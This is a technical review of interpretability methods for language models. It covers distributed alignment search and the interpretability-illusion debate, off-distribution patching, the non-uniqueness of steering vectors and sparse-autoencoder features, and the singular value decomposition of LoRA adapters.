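One test of this used the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. They mainly measured how much patching reduced the logit gap between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100% removes the model's average preference for the correct name, and a larger reduction reverses it.

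| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

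Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half the gap. Most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part, which has no effect when patched alone. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore.)

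They also trained a direction in a block with random weights. They patched along it and added only the resulting change in that block's output to the real block's output. This direction had an even larger effect than the one trained in the real block. The block therefore did not need to have learned anything about names to produce the effect, which is strong evidence that DAS can create a connection rather than find an existing one.

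Using more dimensions did not remove the problem. A trained 100-dimensional subspace in the block reduced the gap by 62%. When Makelov and colleagues patched the disconnected and effective parts as separate dimensions, so that variation in one could no longer change the other, the reduction fell to 17%. In the residual stream, the same change left the effect about as large, at 200% compared with 190% before.

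### Changing a fact without finding where it is stored

In the second experiment, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024, the conference version of the same paper) used 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations, all of which GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. For each pair, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block so that patching along it would change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

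These patches often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part eliminated their effect, and patching the whole hidden activation had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the disconnected part and about 0.4 with the effective part, so most of this difference lay in the part that could not affect the output.

This matters for weight edits too. A rank-one edit changes a block's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, the same form as a rank-one adapter. Let u_A and u_B be the hidden activations at the two subjects. Patching from B into A along v changes the block's output by

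((u_B − u_A)·v)Wv.

An edit with a equal to this vector and b·u_A = 1 makes exactly the same change at that token. The edit also acts at every other token, but in the experiments this had a negligible effect on the predictions.

The converse also held approximately for ROME, a widely used method for editing facts with rank-one updates. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely matched ROME's edits by intervening on one direction. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the rise needed to reach 1. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

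The result offers an explanation for why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, a puzzle Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. An edit is meant to change the model, so working through a dormant pathway is not a defect. But a successful edit shows only that changing the layer can make the model produce the new answer.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. (Geiger is a co-author of both the reply and the conference version of the original.)

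Their best argument is that the three-coordinate network has another equally valid description. The activation's component along each of (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 is x/√2. The output weights turn these components into x and −x, and the third coordinate contributes another x. The network therefore computes x − x + x, and the patch changes one of the two positive copies of x. The algebra gives no reason to treat the third coordinate, rather than the patched copy, as the real one.

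Makelov and colleagues concede this about the example. For GPT-2, they rely on the boundaries between components. The third coordinate corresponds to the signal that bypasses the feed-forward block, and the first two correspond to hidden units inside it. They consider it unlikely that every such block contains meaningful signals that happen to cancel, especially since the effect also appears with random weights. This seems right to me about what training produced, but it assumes that blocks and heads are meaningful units, which the algebra alone doesn't establish.

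Wu and colleagues also argue that the splitting test rejects the direction everyone accepts, (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its effective part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the effective part keeps only 20% of the effect. But this happens because they did not rescale that part to unit length. The patching formula uses the direction twice, once to take the reading and once to write it back, so a vector of length ℓ gives ℓ² times the effect of a unit vector. Here ℓ² is 0.2. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output changes by

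((x' − x)/√5) × √5 = x' − x,

which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes it.

The corrected test doesn't detect (1, 1, 0)/√2 either. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same effective part, up to scale and sign. To detect this direction, the researcher has to treat the first two coordinates as a separate component, with output weights (0, 2). The effective part of (1, 1)/√2 is then the second coordinate, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The splitting test can therefore identify a dormant pathway only after the researcher has chosen the boundaries between components.

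The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got interchange accuracies of 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring the logit gap, because the gap can halve without any answer changing, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

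Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that signals are usually spread over several components, so one component can matter without flipping answers by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. In layer 8, a trained direction scored 0% in any single attention head but about 48% in the combined attention output. A researcher who dismissed the block because of its low accuracy would also have to dismiss every one of those heads.

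Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so the direction may only implement the rule "give the other prompt's answer". The conference version itself says the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. But overfitting doesn't explain the IOI result, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

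Both groups conclude that the layer-8 block hardly contributes to the name-position signal, so they mainly disagree about what counts as a variable the model uses. Wu and colleagues judge a proposed variable by whether interventions on it change behaviour as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues also require the model to transmit the variable that way when nobody intervenes. Explaining ordinary behaviour requires the second standard, because otherwise a reader could wrongly conclude from the trained direction that the block normally passes on this information.

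### When the alignment map can be non-linear

DAS normally learns a rotation R, so it can only find variables that occupy linear subspaces. A model might encode some variables non-linearly. To look for these, a researcher could replace R with a more flexible invertible map φ, apply φ to both activations, swap the chosen coordinates, and apply φ⁻¹ to return to the model's activation space.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

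- there are countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation produces each possible output;
- the network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so φ can keep track of which inputs a swap has combined. It can then map the combination to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer, so φ alone may combine the variables.

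The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does. On the IOI task, a non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised Pythia language models, which can't do the task. Accuracy exceeded 80% in a small untrained network on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They show that a trained map can supply a computation the network lacks.

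One proposed algorithm for the equality task stayed near 50% accuracy even with a non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity. On the IOI task, the learned map failed on the test set when the training and test sets had no names in common, so its high accuracy on new sentences with familiar names did not show that it had captured a general rule.

This proof does not work if φ is restricted to rotations, and in the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress at the task. That is some reason to prefer linear maps. But the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block also came from a linear search, so linearity does not guarantee that the model ordinarily uses what the search finds.

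### When activations leave their natural range

Patching part of an activation usually creates a combination that the model doesn't produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre. They also tested difference-of-means patching, sparse autoencoders and DAS, and found that all three produced activations that differed more from natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

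An experiment is not invalid merely because its intervention creates an activation that no input produces. In the three-coordinate network, even the accepted patch gives (x, 0, x'), which no input produces when x and x' differ. The mismatch is harmless for a claim about the third coordinate, because the first coordinate has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues hold that whether such a mismatch is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

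They construct a harmful case with three ReLU units. The network assigns an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) to class A if any unit is active, meaning that its output is not zero:

- the first unit is active when 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ > 0.5;
- the second is active when h₂ > 0.5;
- the third is active when h₁ + h₂ > h₃ + h₄.

Class A has natural activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), while class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third downstream unit is inactive on all four. Subtracting the class-B mean from the class-A mean gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only the third downstream unit. The answer changes from B to A, as the researcher predicted, but through a unit that never distinguishes A from B on natural inputs.

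Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts, but in others it produces a third class, C, which would not normally appear there. Testing more prompts makes these cases easier to find, but no finite test set covers every context.

One proposed check is to move the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations and see whether the effect remains. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). No unit is active there, so the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural activation.

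The projection check can also remove effects that work through a unit the network uses on natural inputs. Adding the same vector to the other class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which the network assigns to class A through the first unit. That unit is also active on one natural class-A input, but projection still removes the effect. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, and here the nearest point is the average of the two natural class-A activations, which the network doesn't assign to class A.

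Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

On synthetic data, a modified penalty used without the usual behavioural objective reduced a measure of distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, with interchange accuracy above 99% in both cases. It also improved transfer to a separate group of classes, and the distance measured in training accounted for 73% of the variance in transfer accuracy. These results are promising, but they come from a simple setting. The penalty also uses averages, and a small departure from the natural distribution can still activate a dormant unit.

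### Checking for a dormant pathway

The most direct check is to measure what the component does without a patch. Makelov and colleagues measured the block's output along the residual stream direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive. On ordinary sentences, this output differed only slightly with the order of the names, but after the patch it differed strongly and with the opposite sign.

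They similarly checked the trained direction in the residual stream. Among the attention heads and feed-forward blocks, only the heads known to signal name position wrote to it differently depending on the order of the names. They also computed, without DAS, the direction to which the name-copying heads were most sensitive, and its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78. These two checks are better evidence that the model normally uses the pathway than a high patching score is, because neither depends on the patch having worked.

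Splitting a direction into the part a component normally discards and the part that affects its output tests whether the direction's effect depends on the discarded part. Researchers should rescale the part that affects the output to unit length and test it, and also patch the whole component. Neither result is decisive alone, because patching a whole component can have no net effect when real signals inside it cancel.

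All trained directions and maps need held-out tests, which should change the names and wording as well as the sentences. The non-linear maps failed these tests, but the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block passed. An intervention through a dormant pathway can still generalise if the disconnected part also varies with the concept on new inputs. Repeating the search in a network with random weights is a more direct check, because it shows how large an effect the search can produce without any learned mechanism.

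Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier component's signal at the same token can't bypass the patch. This removes the problem they found in feed-forward blocks. But a later layer can still respond to an unnatural value, so researchers still need to compare the patched values with those the model produces by itself.

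## When do the data fail to single out one direction or basis?

In Makelov and colleagues' three-coordinate network, patching along either of two perpendicular directions gave the same output for every pair of inputs, so outputs alone could not determine which direction carried the variable. A direction is identifiable if the observations fix it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as its length. Joshi and colleagues call the set of candidates that fit the observations equally well an equivalence class, and a claim is safe if it holds for every member of that class.

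The data can fail to single out one direction or basis in three main ways. Two directions may differ only by a component that has no effect on the output. The data may fix a subspace but not the axes inside it. Several learned dictionaries may explain the same activations about equally well.

### Components with no effect

Suppose a model's output is the first coordinate of its activation. Adding (1, 1) raises the output by 1, and so does adding (1, −1), although these vectors are perpendicular. They differ by (0, 2), which has no effect on the output.

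Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents of this sort. For a small push α along v, the logits on a prompt x are approximately

o(x) + αJ(x)v,

where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of output changes per unit change in each coordinate of the activation. Its null space is the set of vectors v₀ with J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding such a v₀ to v leaves J(x)v unchanged, so to this approximation the logits stay the same.

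The algebra is right for a single prompt, but Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs on all prompts. Because J(x) varies with the prompt, v₀ must lie in the null space of J(x) for every prompt x. If J(x₁) = (1, 0) and J(x₂) = (0, 1), each null space contains nonzero vectors, but the only vector in both is zero.

Something similar happens in the Llama and Qwen models tested, which rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing logits, so stretching that activation has almost no effect. Every prompt's Jacobian therefore has at least one direction with almost no effect, but that direction depends on the prompt's final activation. The shape of the matrix doesn't force a larger null space, because a vocabulary has many more entries than an activation has dimensions.

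Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up 86% to 94% of the activation space, though the ranks and widths they list imply 93% to 99%. They based the estimate on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on the Jacobian. If they took one activation per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space would appear to be null space regardless of how the model used it.

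A direction along which activations hardly vary may still strongly affect later layers. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the directions with the strongest average effect on later layers can carry arbitrarily little of the variance. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether their low-variance directions lie in the Jacobian's null space.

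Ostrow and colleagues also computed exact Jacobians at 768 points in each of four language models, from the middle layer to the last layer one token later. The Jacobians varied with context, and their average did not resemble the individual ones. They could still share a null space, but one can't infer it from a few prompts or from an average. If a direction raises an output by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, its average effect is zero even though it changes the output on both. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, used an averaged Jacobian to divide Gemma-2-2B's activation space into "live" and "quiet" directions. They warn that the quiet directions may not form an exact null space and may matter in some contexts.

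A weaker version of the argument is probably true. Many directions have little effect on most prompts when added in modest amounts. But the effect grows with the amount added, so these directions do not give an unlimited family of equivalent vectors.

### Do the perturbed vectors really act alike?

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-of-means vector v for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with v and with v + v⊥, where v⊥ is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored how strongly each output showed the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. The authors treat differences below 0.2 as negligible. Sampling noise alone would give about 0.11 if the outputs were independent,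 so the scores show little sign of a difference.

How much this shows depends on the length of v, which they do not report. The cosine between v and v + v⊥ is

‖v‖ / √(‖v‖² + 1).

If v has length 1, the cosine is 0.71 and the perturbation is substantial. If v has length 10, the cosine is 0.995, so we would expect nearly the same behaviour even if every direction mattered.

In a separate test they gave v⊥ the same length as v and measured how far the next-token logits moved. Adding v⊥ to v moved them 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as adding v had moved them from their unsteered values. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. (A shift common to all logits would count in this distance without changing any probability, so the figures may overstate the change somewhat.)

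Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this test as support because adding v⊥ moved the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. Suppose v moves the logits by a distance a, any random vector moves them by b, and the two movements are perpendicular. Adding v⊥ then moves the logits by b, while replacing v moves them by √(a² + b²), so the ratio of the two distances is below 1 for any positive a and b. If a = b, it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, which is what we would expect if v⊥ affected the logits as much as an ordinary random vector does.

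The trait scores also need to be compared with scores from the unsteered model, because two vectors that do nothing would look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, and their test of different strengths starts from zero, but they give no effect size for v against an unsteered model. A difference of 0.12 between two steered conditions could therefore be a small or large part of the total steering effect.

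This matters most for their most striking example, sentiment in Llama. The difference of means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54. If we keep the negative sign and the difference of means, v, raises sentiment by a, then the part of an equally long principal component that lies along v would change sentiment by −0.54a. The part orthogonal to v would have to add 1.54a to match the effect of v. That is possible, but it seems more likely that neither vector had much effect on the score.

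Some other results are less favourable. With 50 perpendicular directions per trait, the mean difference reached 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test across different kinds of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on familiar prompts. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make a given difference look smaller.

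These experiments are compatible with the claim that many vectors have similar effects on a coarse score such as formality, but they do not show the stronger claim that perturbed vectors produce the same outputs. Luo and colleagues give better evidence for the weaker claim, since they used an unsteered model as the baseline when measuring the effects of vectors only loosely aligned with their sycophancy direction.

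Different sets of concepts can also produce the same difference vector. Suppose a model's activations on texts with and without some property differ by (2, 0). This could be one concept with direction (2, 0), or two concepts with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) that changed together. Steering along (2, 0) would change one concept in the first case and two in the second. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proves, within its model of how concepts combine, that the difference vector does not determine how much steering will interfere with other concepts.

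### Rotating the axes of a subspace

Ablating a whole subspace leaves an ambiguity that is exact. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors, and let R be any rotation. Then UR is another basis for the same subspace, and

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ.

The ablated activation (I − UUᵀ)h is therefore the same for both bases, on every input and for every outcome measure, so more data cannot distinguish them. Khan and colleagues removed their whole emotion subspace, so their result applies to the subspace and not to any one emotion in it. Patching a whole subspace gives h + UUᵀ(h̃ − h), which is also the same for both bases. Steele and colleagues always switched the model's answer with four trained dimensions, but the individual axes may not be meaningful.

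Ablating axes one at a time can give different results in different bases, so the credit each axis gets depends on the basis. Suppose again that the output is the first coordinate, and let h = (2, 0). Ablating (1, 0) reduces the output from 2 to 0, and ablating (0, 1) changes nothing. With the rotated axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, ablating either one reduces the output from 2 to 1. One axis is therefore responsible for the whole output in the original basis, but both axes contribute equally in the rotated one. We have a reason to prefer the original basis here, because we know that the output depends on one coordinate. If many later components each use a different combination of the two coordinates, there may be no reason to prefer either basis.

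Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the subspace for a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. The subspace must still be separate from unrelated concepts. A short derivation in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* shows that if the learned directions are arbitrary linear mixtures of all the concepts, steering along one of them can change every concept.

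### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Reconstruction accuracy alone does not single out one dictionary for a sparse autoencoder. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_dec with W_dec M and the feature activations f with M⁻¹f leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because (W_dec M)(M⁻¹f) = W_dec f. The factors of a LoRA update have the same freedom. In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity requirement is supposed to remove this freedom. If every activation lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), a dictionary with those directions needs one active feature at a time, while one rotated by 45 degrees needs two. But if activations are spread evenly across all directions in the plane, rotating the dictionary changes neither its accuracy nor its sparsity.

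In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by comparing encoder vectors and once by comparing decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, where each had about 32,000 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000.

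Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had good explanations, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that another run would find the same feature. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap.

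Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. They count a reappearance whenever any decoder direction in another SAE has a cosine of at least 0.7, which is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's rule. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it does so at most 5% of the time. The results depend on the type of SAE:

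| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the k largest) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 dictionaries are much more reproducible but explain less of the variance, so we can't choose the best dictionary by reproducibility alone. More training doesn't remove the instability in TopK dictionaries, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

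Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in different runs, so they were not simply noise. To show how this could happen, they made artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but an SAE feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the subspaces have an effective dimension around 60% that of the whole space, so they would overlap considerably by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that their artificial example does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

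Ablating one unstable feature therefore tests a direction that another training run would probably not have produced. The result is a valid measurement of that direction's effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is a unit of the model's computation. Ablating the subspace spanned by a group of unstable features is likely to give a more reproducible result. Unstable features also seem to matter less. Masking them changed GPT-2's next-token loss much less than masking stable features, even when four times as many unstable features were masked to compensate for their being active less often.

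### Several explanations of one network

The data can also fail to single out one explanation of which components a network uses and what each one does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every circuit, meaning a subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

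They also started from two proposed algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange test, with some for each algorithm. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. The number of explanations grew in larger networks. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

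These counts overstate the problem in one respect, since 85 circuits in a network with six hidden units must overlap heavily. The circuit test also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient by itself, not whether the full network relies on it. But the 159 mappings did pass intervention tests on the full network, so intervening does not guarantee a unique explanation.

Méloux and colleagues caution that results from tiny networks may not carry over to language models. Yavuz (2026) tested three language models of one to two billion parameters on two-step questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* One question about *The Lion King*, for example, has the answer "Scar" and the intermediate step "Simba". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values at the last token with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the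 model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the preferred answer. In the *Lion King* case, the smallest sufficient subset had 4, 8 or 7 of the 12 neurons, depending on the model.

Two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each change the answer may be portions of one distributed signal, so they do not establish that these models contain two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects nearly add up, with a scaled additive model explaining 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. If effects add, two such subsets can exist whenever the group's total effect is large enough to overcome the model's original preference twice. Additivity would also explain why Yavuz found such pairs in 13 of 15 cases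 where the original preference was weak but only 4 of 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

Different search methods can also produce different circuits. With redundant components, restoring one can reveal a contribution that corrupting it misses, as in the two-carrier example. If a behaviour instead needs both components, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not repair it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this difference. Two researchers can therefore report different circuits for the same model just because one corrupts components and the other restores them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices of this kind and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, which would mean that they are not just alternative descriptions of one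 mechanism.

### What can narrow the possibilities

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), sparsity can make a dictionary unique, up to the order and scale of its features, if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and the dictionary satisfies a structural condition such as the spark condition. That condition requires every small set of the dictionary's directions to be linearly independent. Linear dependence can make it unclear which features are active. For example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could be the third feature alone or the first two together. Any three of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane are also linearly dependent.

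*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result that does not require knowing the number of features in advance. The result assumes, among other things, that each activation contains few features and that their directions are nearly perpendicular. We don't know whether language models satisfy these conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that make the sparse codes unique. Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective.

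Assuming that the coordinates are independent can determine the axes within a subspace. Suppose two coordinates a and b independently take the values 1 and −1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Exactly one of these is zero for any values of a and b, so they are not independent. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, fit the assumption. If a and b instead have independent normal distributions with equal variance, every rotation fits equally well.

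Observing several environments helps single out directions when concepts vary separately across them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts, and proves that sufficiently varied pairs identify a separate steering vector for each concept, up to order and scale. Joshi and colleagues point out that the method won't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

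Interventions narrow the possibilities only if the remaining candidates predict different results. Ablating a whole subspace again can't distinguish between its axes, but changing one axis at a time and measuring several outputs might. Joshi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which a penalty favouring perpendicular features reduced interference between them under intervention.

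An assumption that gives a unique answer may still give the wrong one. Principal components, for example, are unique up to sign whenever their variances differ, but later layers may not use those axes. A researcher therefore needs reason to think the assumption holds for the model, as well as a proof that it singles out one basis.

### Claims that survive without a unique direction

The measured effect of an intervention still holds when the data don't single out one direction. If adding v makes a model more formal on the tested prompts, that remains true even if many other vectors would do the same, and a steering vector can be useful without being unique. Similarly, uncertainty about a subspace's axes doesn't invalidate claims about the subspace itself.

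Claims about readings are less secure. Suppose v = (1, 0) and v₀ = (0, 1), and v₀ has no effect on the output. Steering with v and with v + v₀ gives the same results, but the activation (0, 5) has a dot product of 0 with v and 5 with v + v₀. A researcher who found v + v₀ by steering and then used it to monitor the model could get a high reading unrelated to the behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. For example, two steering vectors might act alike on every prompt about customer service but differ on prompts about code, where J(x)v₀ is no longer zero. Testing both vectors on such prompts is the most direct way to find out whether their difference matters.

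## Which parts of a trained adapter carry its behaviour?

A LoRA adapter's weight update ΔW = BA is a known matrix, so researchers can delete any part of it and rerun the model, but they first have to decide what counts as a part. Splitting ΔW into columns of B and their matching rows of A is arbitrary, because other choices of B and A give the same ΔW.

### Components that don't depend on the factors

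LoRA factors have the same freedom as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix R.

Two adapters with identical effects on the model can give different ablation results. Suppose the update ΔW = BA has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), where B is the identity matrix and A equals ΔW. The first component, which is the first column of B times the first row of A, has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). If R has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then replacing B with BR = R and A with R⁻¹A, which has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), leaves ΔW unchanged. The first component, however, now has rows (2, −1) and (0, 0). On the input (0, 1), the whole update adds (0, 1) to the layer's output. Deleting the first component leaves this at (0, 1) with the original factors, but changes it to (1, 1) with the new ones.

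The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem because it depends only on ΔW. It splits the example into a component of strength 2 along (1, 0) and a component of strength 1 along (0, 1), whichever factors we start from. The only choice left is whether to reverse the signs of a component's input and output directions together, which doesn't change the component.

The SVD does not give unique components when singular values are equal. If ΔW is the identity matrix, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are valid directions, but so are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same ambiguity as in rotating the axes of an activation subspace. When singular values are nearly equal, small changes in ΔW can change the components greatly. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has components along the coordinate axes, while the nearly identical matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has the same singular values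 but components at 45 degrees to those axes. A little more training could therefore replace both components.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute the SVD without ever building the full matrix. They write B = Q_B T_B and Aᵀ = Q_A T_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors and each T is a small r × r matrix. Then

ΔW = Q_B (T_B T_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

If the SVD of the small matrix in brackets is ÛΣV̂ᵀ, the update has output directions Q_B Û, input directions Q_A V̂ and singular values Σ. Computing them this way took 0.8 milliseconds per update, compared with 73 for the direct method. Han and colleagues then trained a network to predict an adapter's properties from these components alone. It predicted accuracy on science questions with a mean error of 0.32 percentage points. When they rewrote the factors at random, the predictions barely changed, but without the SVD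 step the predictions became much worse. The components therefore contain information about what an adapter does, but predicting its properties from them does not show which component produces the behaviour.

### Large components are not always important

A component's singular value describes its strength only for an input that lies along its input direction. For real inputs x, the average squared size of what the adapter adds is

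mean of ‖ΔWx‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² × mean of (vⱼ·x)².

The update's functional energy is the sum of its squared singular values σⱼ², each multiplied by the mean squared reading along the corresponding input direction. Its parameter energy is just Σⱼ σⱼ². If two components have singular values of 2 and 1 and mean squared readings of 0.1 and 1, they contribute 0.4 and 1 to the functional energy, so the component with the smaller singular value accounts for 71% of it.

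*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) compares ways of rescaling the singular values of trained adapters. When two versions of a module had equal parameter energy, their functional energies still differed by a median factor of 2.88, so calling a control "energy-matched" is ambiguous without specifying which energy. Matching functional energy reproduced much of the benefit of the paper's rescaling method, so much of that benefit came from changing the overall strength of the update.

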